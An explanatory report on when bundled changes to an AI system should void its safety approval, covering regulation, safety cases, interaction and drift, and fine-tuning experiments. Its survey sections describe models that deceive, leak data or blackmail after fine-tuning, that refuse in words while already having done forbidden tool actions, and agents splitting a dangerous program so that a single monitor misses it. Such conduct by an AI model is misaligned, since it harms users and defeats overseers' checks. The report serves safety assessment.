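# When Combined Changes Should Void an Earlier AI Safety Approval

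## What an AI safety approval covers and what can change after it

An AI safety approval is a decision by a regulator, an assessor or a developer that people may use a specific AI system or method in a specific way. It is based on evidence about one version of the system in one setup. Developers and their customers then keep changing the system. They train it further, connect it to other software, adjust its safeguards and give it new tasks. Someone may check each change separately and find nothing wrong, while nobody checks the system with all the changes combined.

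### Who grants approvals

Regulators, assessors and companies judge different things when they approve a system. For many medical devices, the maker must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. The agency first establishes that the two devices have the same intended use and that any technical differences between them raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. It then reviews the performance data. After clearance, the maker itself decides whether a modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, or if the maker wants to sell the device for a new use, the maker must apply again.

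The EU's AI Act judges a system against set requirements rather than a comparison product. The requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, and cover matters such as data governance, accuracy and human oversight. The Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils those requirements (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, carries out the assessment or brings in an outside body. There is little experience with these assessments yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the duty to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, for example, applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

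Developers of general-purpose models also make their own release decisions, often by applying a safety framework. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a framework as a company-wide policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and outlines the mitigations required above them. The company writes the framework and can change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how these documents change, records one framework in which a "High" rating first meant not releasing the model and later meant deploying it with mitigations. The later rule could allow a release that the earlier rule forbade, so such an approval means little unless it specifies which version of the framework the company applied.

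### Why the approval concerns a configured system

A model is only one part of what these bodies approve. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI, uses the term *configured system* for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and setting of use. A model's benchmark scores don't show whether it can use a tool that moves money, whether it reads documents that a stranger may have tampered with, or whether its human reviewers approve everything.

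*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), an FDA draft guidance on drugs, defines model risk as a combination of the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, rather than as something intrinsic to the model. It gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI model sorts participants in a drug trial into those who need 24 hours of hospital monitoring and those who can go home. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction and the model alone decides who stays, so FDA rates the risk as high. In the second, an AI system checks whether vials of an injectable drug are filled to the correct level. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium. It follows that if the manufacturer stopped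 sampling batches, the risk would rise to high even though the model hadn't changed.

Evidence about one configuration can mislead about another. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output varied with how users accessed it and whether it had access to search. An organisation that relies on tests of a single access route cannot know whether its own users will see the same behaviour. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators may deliberately switch off some safeguards to see behaviour that those safeguards would suppress. Such a test can show what a model can do, but the tested system is configured differently from the one customers will get.

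### The validity envelope

An approval's *validity envelope* is the set of configurations, uses and conditions for which its supporting evidence holds. Several industries have older, related concepts.

- *Intended use* is the purpose for which those legally responsible for a product mean it to serve. US device law, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), infers it from labels, advertising and the circumstances of sale, and recognises that a later seller can change it.
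- *Context of use*, the term in the FDA's drug guidance, is the specific role and scope of a model in answering a particular question.
- *Operational design domain* comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as certain roads or times of day.

The validity envelope covers the system's purpose, role and surroundings, as well as its model version, tools and safeguards. A system outside its envelope may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is, and there may be no outward sign that it has left the envelope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, observes that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure. Automated driving has gone furthest in dealing with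 this problem. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to a human driver.

### Four kinds of change

Srivastava's worked example is an invented AI agent that handles refunds. Suppose a retailer holds an approval for such an agent to grant refunds up to a fixed limit, which a server enforces whatever the model writes. The retailer could change the *weights*, the numbers inside the model that training sets, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, in this case on past refund decisions. It could also change the *tools and scaffolding*. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, remember, call tools and act over many steps. For example, the retailer could give the agent a memory of earlier customers or a tool that pays straight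 into bank accounts. A change to the *safeguards* could be as small as raising the limit on the server. The retailer could also change the *domain of use* by licensing the agent to an insurer to settle claims, possibly without changing any code.

Changes in the domain of use are easy to overlook. *Update Opacity* (2026), which sorts changes to high-risk systems under the AI Act, gives the examples of a new target population and a move from supporting a decision to making it automatically. If such a change alters the purpose that the original assessment covered, it counts as a "substantial modification", and the provider needs a new assessment.

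The four kinds of change overlap. If the retailer stops asking staff to confirm each refund, it removes a safeguard and also turns the system from an adviser into a decision-maker. A company that classifies this as only one kind of change may run only the checks for that kind. An envelope can also shrink when the system itself has not changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incidents and newly discovered hazards among the events that call for reassessment.

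### Three kinds of bundle

A *bundle* is two or more changes in force together. In the simplest case, a developer ships them in one release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it combined several adjustments in an update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days. A single developer controls all the changes and can test the release as a whole. The risk is that separate teams test separate changes and treat the release as having passed because each change did.

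Changes made one after another are harder to recognize as a bundle, because the developer sees only one at a time. Whether the developer notices their combined effect depends largely on the baseline, the version it compares the new one with. If the refund agent's owner always compares this month's version with last month's, the agent can end up far from the approved version without any single large change. Comparing each new version with the approved one would reveal the difference, but someone has to keep the approved version and its test results usable.

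Bundles of changes can also come from more than one company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI applications run on someone else's model, which the supplier may update without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration it approved. Suppose the refund agent also takes a fraud score from a second vendor's system, and that vendor recalibrates its scores in the same week that the model's supplier updates the model. Both suppliers may have tested their own work properly, but only the retailer runs the two systems together, and it may not know that either has changed.

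### From recording a change to revoking an approval

When a system changes, the mildest response is to *record* the change and carry on. In a *review*, a person considers whether the existing evidence still applies. A *retest* produces new evidence. The responsible body can also *restrict* the system to certain tasks, users or volumes, *roll back* to an earlier version, or *revoke* the approval, after which nobody may use the system under it. A re-review is a fresh judgement of whether the approval still holds. It may be full or partial, and it can end in any of these responses.

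Srivastava proposes choosing among the milder responses based on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on what changed. Each piece of evidence would come with a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is.

| Size of the change | Peripheral component | Relevant component | Critical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor change | No effect | Review | Retest |
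| Major change | Review | Retest | Invalid |

If an entry is "No effect", someone still records the change. If it is "Invalid", the evidence no longer supports the claim, and if the approval relied on that evidence, the authority that granted the approval must review it. The scheme's appeal is that it keeps the review in proportion to the change, so a reworded prompt does not require reviewing the whole system again. Srivastava presents the entries as illustrative defaults, and nobody has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions.

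The scheme assesses each change separately. If two relevant components each undergo a minor change, each change leads to a review, but the table does not cover the combination. Srivastava acknowledges a related gap, that the method does not model the accumulation of many patches, and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change.

Under Srivastava's rules, when evidence is missing or unfavourable on a point that could lead to severe or irreversible harm, a restriction must name a control outside the model that blocks the route to that harm, and there must be evidence that the control works. Offering the system to fewer people is not enough, because it reduces the number of people exposed but leaves the route open.

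The retailer can roll back only if the earlier version is still available, and a supplier may have retired the old model. Revocation requires somebody with the power to order it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore pairs its triggers for revalidation, the conditions that oblige an institution to reassess, with an authority to suspend use.

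### Safety cases

A *safety case* is the document that most fully sets out why an approver should accept a system. Buhl and colleagues define it, essentially, as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses an acceptable level of risk in a particular setting of use. Typically the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or company board uses it to decide. Safety cases spread through industries such as petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The first global regulation for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also takes a safety-case approach, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Buhl and colleagues say that practitioners mostly consider safety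 cases effective, although there is little empirical evidence either way and critics say they can give false assurance.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for a general-purpose model. In their example, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model cannot cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who have tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. The scope corresponds to a validity envelope and describes the model, its safeguards and who may use it.

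The scope of their sketch also includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from better scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training using over 10% of the computing power that went into the original training run. Once the system exceeds these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice for a real system, but it is unusually specific about when an approval should expire.

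Suppose a developer uses nearly all of both allowances. The system is still within scope, but whether it should be depends on how the developer estimated the buffer. If it estimated the gain from scaffolding on the original model, and the gain from training with the original scaffolding, it has no estimate for a retrained model in improved scaffolding, which is the system people will use. The retailer with a fine-tuned agent and a new payment tool is in the same position. When does separate approval of the parts fail to cover the whole?

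## Why changes that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Approving changes separately can miss the risks of combining them in three ways. Two changes can *interact*, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Small, individually acceptable losses can add up to *cumulative drift* from the approved version. And when one system uses another's output, a change to one, even an improvement, can cause a *mismatch* with the other.

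### Interaction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the refund agent's approval sets a limit of 10 harms per 10,000 tasks. A harm happens when the agent attempts something unsafe, such as paying a fraudster, and the attempt takes effect because nothing blocks it. The harm rate is therefore the chance of an unsafe attempt multiplied by the chance that it takes effect. The retailer fine-tunes the model, which makes unsafe attempts ten times as common. It also gives the agent new tools, which raise the share of unsafe attempts that take effect from 1% to 50%.

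| Version | Chance of an unsafe attempt | Chance that it takes effect | Harms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned only | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| New tools only | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |
| Both changes | 1% | 50% | 50 |

Each change alone stays within the limit, but together they exceed it fivefold. An approver who tested the changes separately might add their effects, 0.9 and 4.9, to the original 0.1 and expect about 6 harms. That estimate is far too low because the new tools multiply the model's rate of unsafe attempts, and the retailer tested them with the old model.

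An approver who understood this structure could multiply the two increases instead. Ten times as many attempts, each fifty times as likely to take effect, gives 500 times the original rate, which is correct here. But multiplying works only if neither change affects the other factor. If fine-tuning also shifted the model's attempts toward the kinds that the new tools let through, the true rate would be more than 500 times the original. The approver can rule this out only by testing the two changes together.

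*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a batch of changes that went wrong in this way. The paper studies a system that detects forged medical scans and improves itself by writing notes and image-analysis tools, while its weights stay fixed. One of its tests compared results with and without each proposed change on 100 images, and rejected the change if it reduced the number of correct answers by more than one. In one run, the system adopted seven changes at once, each of which had passed individually. It had originally recognised 60% of genuine scans and 99% of forgeries. After the batch, it recognised 94% of genuine scans but only 72% of forgeries, and ten further rounds of changes did not fix the drop in forgery detection. Overall accuracy was 83%, slightly higher than the original system's, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

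This may not have been an interaction in the strict sense. The test counted all correct answers together, so a change could pass by reducing false alarms while missing more forgeries. The missed forgeries from seven such changes would add up even if the changes did not interact. Chen and Feng added a check on the whole batch, which catches both interactions and accumulated losses. It rejects a batch if the recognition rate for either genuine scans or forgeries moves sharply. It made no false rejections in 40 rounds, though only on this one detector. They also found that the test of individual changes became nearly useless after the failure, because it was comparing each proposal with a detector that already worked badly.

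### Cumulative drift

The choice of comparison matters even if every test works properly. No trial of a realistic size can prove that two versions perform identically, so testers usually allow a small difference. In medicine, a *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators expect the margin to preserve part of the standard treatment's effect, typically at least half, and to be clinically acceptable.

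Suppose an approved model answers 95% of questions correctly, and its developer passes any update that scores at most one percentage point below the previous version. Five updates that each lower the score by one point would all pass, leaving the model at 90%. If the developer compared each update with the approved version instead, the second would fail.

Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, says it happens when one trial compares drug B with drug A and the next compares drug C with drug B. The article recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials against placebo. Flawed trials make the problem worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because the two groups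 become more alike. A software developer could make the same mistake if some users in the test group still had the old version.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in medical algorithms. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that an algorithm detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. They compared policies that judged updates against different earlier versions.

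In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The manufacturer alternated which one it lowered, so both gradually fell. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the specificity of the final approved version, and sensitivity was nearly the same.

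| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the last approved version allowed the steady decline to continue. Comparing them only with the original version prevented most of the decline, but did worse in the second simulation. There, the algorithm had already improved well beyond the original, so an update could be much worse than the current version and still pass. The policy that used the original version approved about 43 versions, compared with about four for the policy that used the last approved version. A regulator that sets the baseline by rule therefore has to decide whether to protect only the original level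 of safety or later improvements too.

Comparing with every approved version worked well in both cases. Feng and colleagues combined it with a limit on errors, because any test sometimes passes a bad update. If that happens 5% of the time, a manufacturer who submits twenty bad updates can expect one approval. Their stricter policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses part of this allowance, and the manufacturer regains that part as old tests leave the window. A more permissive policy also gives the manufacturer extra allowance for proving that a version is superior to earlier ones.

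In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, the stricter policy had a lower average specificity over the whole run (75.3%) than a policy that approved everything (79.0%). Its guarantee also depends on a stable patient population. When Feng and colleagues made the relative performance of the versions change frequently, the policy ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% if the original version had been kept. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that control errors when the data shift.

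Developers may also lack fresh data for testing each update. One aim of *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, an FDA research project with Feng, is to approve a series of updates by reusing a single benchmark dataset. But a developer who sees the results each time may gradually fit the algorithm to the benchmark. Feng and colleagues concluded that neither their stricter policy nor the more permissive one can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that a regulator that wants both could perhaps have experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

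### Mismatch between chained systems

When two systems are chained together, a single change may be enough to cause harm. Suppose the refund agent rejects any customer whose fraud score is above 80. The vendor recalibrates the scores to match the actual probability of fraud, and customers who used to score 85 now score 60. The scores are more accurate, but the agent starts paying people it used to reject, even though its code is the same. The retailer may not run any tests, because it hasn't changed anything.

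If the retailer notices, it can lower its threshold to suit the new scores. But the two companies' changes now depend on each other. If the vendor rolls back its update because of an unrelated fault, the old, higher scores return and the agent rejects honest customers against the lowered threshold. Rolling back is usually a cautious step, but here it creates a combination that nobody has tested.

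Retraining the second system does not always help either. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one machine-learning model can worsen the models that use its output, even after those models are retrained. They observed this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with stereo cameras. A model can make fewer errors overall but more of the kind that harm the next model's performance. The problem can arise wherever one system uses another's output, including in hospitals that connect AI products from different vendors.

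### What can be proved about combined systems

Several formal results from 2026 address whether safe parts make a safe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities together produce others. A system is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability. Spera's proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole needs only one rule, under which two harmless capabilities together produce a forbidden one. For example, one agent might be able to read stored card numbers but not send them anywhere, while another can email anyone but can't read the numbers. A system with both capabilities can leak the numbers.

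Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's method for checking a particular configuration is more useful. Given the full list of rules, a computer can quickly work out everything the configuration can do. Writing that list is hard, because an approver will not include a rule for a dangerous combination they have not thought of.

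The model also assumes that removing something from a safe system leaves it safe. That is reasonable for capabilities but wrong for safeguards. The refund agent may be safe with a payment tool and a server-enforced limit, but unsafe with the payment tool alone. An approver could get around this by treating "no refund limit" as a capability, but would have to do the same for every safeguard that someone might remove. The model doesn't include probabilities either, so it cannot represent fine-tuning that only makes unsafe attempts more common.

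Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents' tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that required several capabilities at once. These were ordinary dependencies, not harms, so the figure suggests that capabilities often combine but does not measure how often the combination is dangerous.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that exchange messages. The proof uses senders, which transmit a code number and stop, and receivers, which run a dangerous program only when they receive their own code. Every agent is harmless alone, because a receiver without a sender never gets a code. A sender and a receiver are dangerous together only if their codes match.

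A list of approved agents therefore cannot permit every safe pair without also permitting a dangerous one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But then the list also permits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

Franco and Gershenson designed these agents for the proof, so the proof does not show how often real agents combine badly. It also does not rule out a stricter list. An approver could reject every receiver because some message would make it run the dangerous program. All the remaining pairs would then be safe, but the approver would also have banned many harmless pairs. This means judging a component by what it could do with any input it might receive, not only by what it does alone.

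The approver could instead check the whole system. Franco and Gershenson prove that if the agents' memory and the numbers they handle have fixed limits, a computer can in principle always determine whether a system is safe. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also construct two agents that each run half of a dangerous program, so a monitor that watches only one of them would detect nothing forbidden. A monitor would need access to both agents to put the halves together, but the agents may belong to different companies.

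Approvers can still draw conclusions about the whole system from its parts if they know what each part relies on. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has an obligation that it must meet, assuming the others meet theirs. These obligations can certify safety only if together they logically guarantee the safety goal for the whole system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that even a system that keeps to its contract is safe only under certain assumptions about its surroundings. For example, an agent's records may show that a payment was within budget even though the payment service charged extra fees. The paper proposes that developers supply guarantees with each software module and build the assumptions about the whole deployment from them. It should then be possible to see which assumptions need rechecking when a module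 changes.

Engineers often estimate a combined system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

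When every part of a system has to succeed, multiplying the parts' success rates underestimates the system's reliability if the parts tend to fail on the same tasks. Shared failures are dangerous when one part is meant to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the retailer adds a second AI agent to review refunds, and each agent misses 10% of fraudulent claims. If the agents failed independently, only 1% of fraudulent claims would get past both. With the 90% overlap in failures that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, about 9.5% would, so the second agent would add almost no protection. A later update that moved both agents onto the same model could therefore remove most of a safeguard without changing either agent's own test results. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability certificates to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that they tested, so an upgrade to any model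 requires a new certificate.

### The cost of testing combinations

Where no proof is available, approvers must rely on tests, and rare harms take many trials to rule out. If a system causes harm with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without harm, an approver can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For a limit of 10 harms per 10,000 tasks, each configuration needs about 3,000 trials without harm, and the trials must resemble real use.

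A system that complies with the limit can easily fail such a test. The refund agent with only the new tools causes 5 harms per 10,000 tasks, half the limit, but has a 78% chance of causing at least one harm in 3,000 trials. The retailer would then need a larger test to show that the agent complies. Detecting a very bad combination takes far fewer trials. The agent with both changes causes 50 harms per 10,000 tasks and has a 95% chance of causing at least one in 600 trials. A developer who cannot run enough trials to prove every combination safe can still look for the worst ones.

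The number of combinations grows quickly. Six changes that can each be on or off make 64 configurations, which would require 192,000 trials at 3,000 each. *Pairwise testing* reduces this by testing every pair of changes in all four possible states (both on, both off, or only one of them on) without testing every combination of all six. Six configurations are enough:

| Configuration | Changes that are on |
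|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, D, F |
| 3 | A, C, E, F |
| 4 | A, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, E |
| 6 | B, D, E, F |

This takes 18,000 trials. But none of the six configurations includes all the changes, so a developer who plans to release them together would also need to test that configuration. The six also never combine changes A, B and C, so they would miss a harm that requires all three.

If the developer releases only one configuration, it can test just that one. This takes 3,000 trials and covers every interaction between the changes, including those among three or more. It is enough only if nobody uses any other configuration. A customer may switch off one feature, a gradual rollout may give some users four of the six changes, or an engineer may roll back one change after a fault. Each case creates a configuration the developer has not tested. The developer can limit the number of trials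 by preventing such variations, or by deciding in advance which ones to allow and testing those.

The case for testing pairs or small groups of changes comes largely from research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how many conditions had to coincide to trigger a software failure. One study covered 15 years of medical device recalls. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most failures and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* puts the maximum at four to six conditions in the studies it lists, but describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". In one of those studies, the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

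Testing pairs of values therefore finds many faults but can miss a large share. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which it could identify from 50% to 97% of faults. Testing larger combinations finds more. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, estimated that tests covering every combination of four values would detect more than 95% of the errors in the browser and server software they studied.

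It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. NIST's researchers counted conditions in conventional software, such as an altitude of zero together with a volume below a certain level. Fine-tuning might count as one change on a developer's list, but it can alter a model's response to almost any input. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, also say that testing small combinations can replace exhaustive testing only if the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. An AI agent that remembers earlier customers and takes many steps on each task does not meet that requirement. For such an agent, pairwise testing is a reasonable way to search for dangerous combinations, but a clean result is weak evidence that untested combinations are safe.

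## Experiments that change the model, the tools or both

The refund agent's harm rates were invented, but researchers have measured how fine-tuning, tool access, prompt changes and compression affect real models. Most of these experiments make one change at a time, and can show whether a safety test the model passed earlier still applies after that change. Only experiments that combine changes can show whether the changes interact, and there are far fewer of them.

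The most common measure is *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that unchanged models switched between refusing and complying on 5–12% of prompts when the researchers repeated the test, even at the setting meant to make output repeatable. Some of these switches came from the AI judge that scored the answers. A few changed answers after an update are therefore no evidence that the update had an effect.

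### Ordinary fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on two general collections of questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained each of two newer open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, five times on each collection. They gave every version 440 unsafe instructions, and both models complied substantially more often after training on either collection.

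Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers that Llama had written itself. Training on those did much less damage, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or format of the data matters more than training itself. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After a model was fine-tuned on harmless instructions, the share of its Korean answers that a safety classifier judged harmful rose by about 14 percentage points, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect.

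Good results on the new task do not show that a model is still safe. In another test in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuning a model to summarise news improved its summaries but also raised the harmful share by 4.5 points. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on harmless coding tasks, the model's success rate on a benchmark for agents rose by 33%. On a benchmark of harmful coding requests, its compliance rose by 28% and its refusals fell by 17%. A retailer that tested its fine-tuned agent only on refunds would see the improvement but miss any increase in harmful behaviour.

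In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning weakened refusals in some of the 138 models studied but not in others. Where refusals weakened, the researchers could still tell from the model's internal activity whether a request was harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, which is that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into refusal. If that is right, a model's ability to identify harmful requests in a test is weak evidence that it will refuse them.

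Developers often fine-tune a model several times, producing a bundle of successive changes. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained two models on three tasks in sequence: question answering, summarisation and coding. In one ordering, harmful compliance ended at 75% for a Mistral model and 41% for a Llama model. Averaged over three orderings, the Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 72% to 15%. This loss was avoidable, because with *replay*, which mixes earlier examples into later training, the refusal rate ended at 99%.

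Safety training also largely survived further training in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). The researchers trained tool-using models to act safely, then trained them again to be helpful. They expected the second round to undo most of the safety gain, but 84% of it remained. Their 144 simulated tasks were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, whereas most other studies use requests that a model should refuse. These two kinds of safety may fade at different rates, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

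### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training data covered only code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

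Later studies found the effect less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Larger models were more susceptible in that study, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 training datasets, found no clear relationship with size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in response length.

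A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's size or the subject of the training data whether fine-tuning will have this effect. The result also depends on which behavior is tested. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on examples of tool use and placed it in simulated workplaces. It leaked information in about 24% of runs, up from 4.6%, and filtering the training data barely reduced the leaks. It used blackmail in under 3% of runs and never schemed in a separate set of tests. An approver who ran only the scheming tests would have missed the increase in leaks.

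### Merging models

Developers can also *merge* fine-tuned models by blending their weights into a single model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its component models do.

The experimental evidence on ordinary merges is more reassuring, though there is little of it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on ten merges, each combining two of five task-specific models based on Llama 2. The merged models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests was zero in a standard test without attack techniques. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged each of two instruction-trained models with the raw model it came from. Safety scores for toxic text fell towards those of the raw models, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat.

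According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), an attacker can deliberately design models that each pass as safe but produce harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time once merged. The risk is lower for a developer that merges its own models than for one that downloads them from strangers, but neither can rely solely on test results for the individual models.

### Repeated runs of the same training

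An approval of a fine-tuned model may cover only the model the assessor tested, or every model the same training process produces. The second is a much bigger claim because training involves randomness. A *random seed* sets, among other things, the order in which the model sees its training examples, so a different seed produces a different model.

For refusals, the difference between seeds is sometimes small. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the standard deviation of harmful compliance across seeds was 0.5 to 2.5 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three training recipes. The gap was at most 2.3 points for harmful answers but reached 8 points for unnecessary refusals. Fraser and colleagues found more variation. In their most extreme case, the same training produced harmful compliance of 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

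*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* contains a larger test of a different skill, detecting *hallucinations* (answers that an AI system has made up). The researchers trained models using 36 recipes and ran each recipe 59 times with different seeds. A run passed if its model scored at least 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above 70%, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 88% even though 12 of its 59 runs failed, several of them scoring close to chance.

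Such detectors often serve as safeguards, and a broken one may flag nothing, just as a working one does when there is nothing to flag. Under the method in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a developer needs 22 consecutive successful runs to be 90% confident that a recipe fails at most one time in ten. The result does not carry over to new data. A recipe that never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers failed in 20 of 29 runs when the researchers applied it to dialogue. If the retailer retrained the refund agent every month on recent cases, each retraining would be a new recipe, and the retailer would need to test each model before using it.

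### Tools, prompts and compression around a fixed model

A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and medicine, and asked them to do things they should not. In some runs a model refused in its written reply but had already carried out the forbidden action with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the model to check that each action was authorised. Evaluators who read only the replies would count these runs as safe.

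Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the system prompt between neutral, cautious and tool-encouraging instructions. This changed the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A developer could turn the most sensitive model's pass into a fail by editing one paragraph of instructions.

Documents can have a similar effect. Many companies connect a model to a search system that adds relevant documents to each request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with them, even when the documents were safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Rajan and Saravanan (2026) tested five open models and found that harmless documents caused this problem in only some of them.

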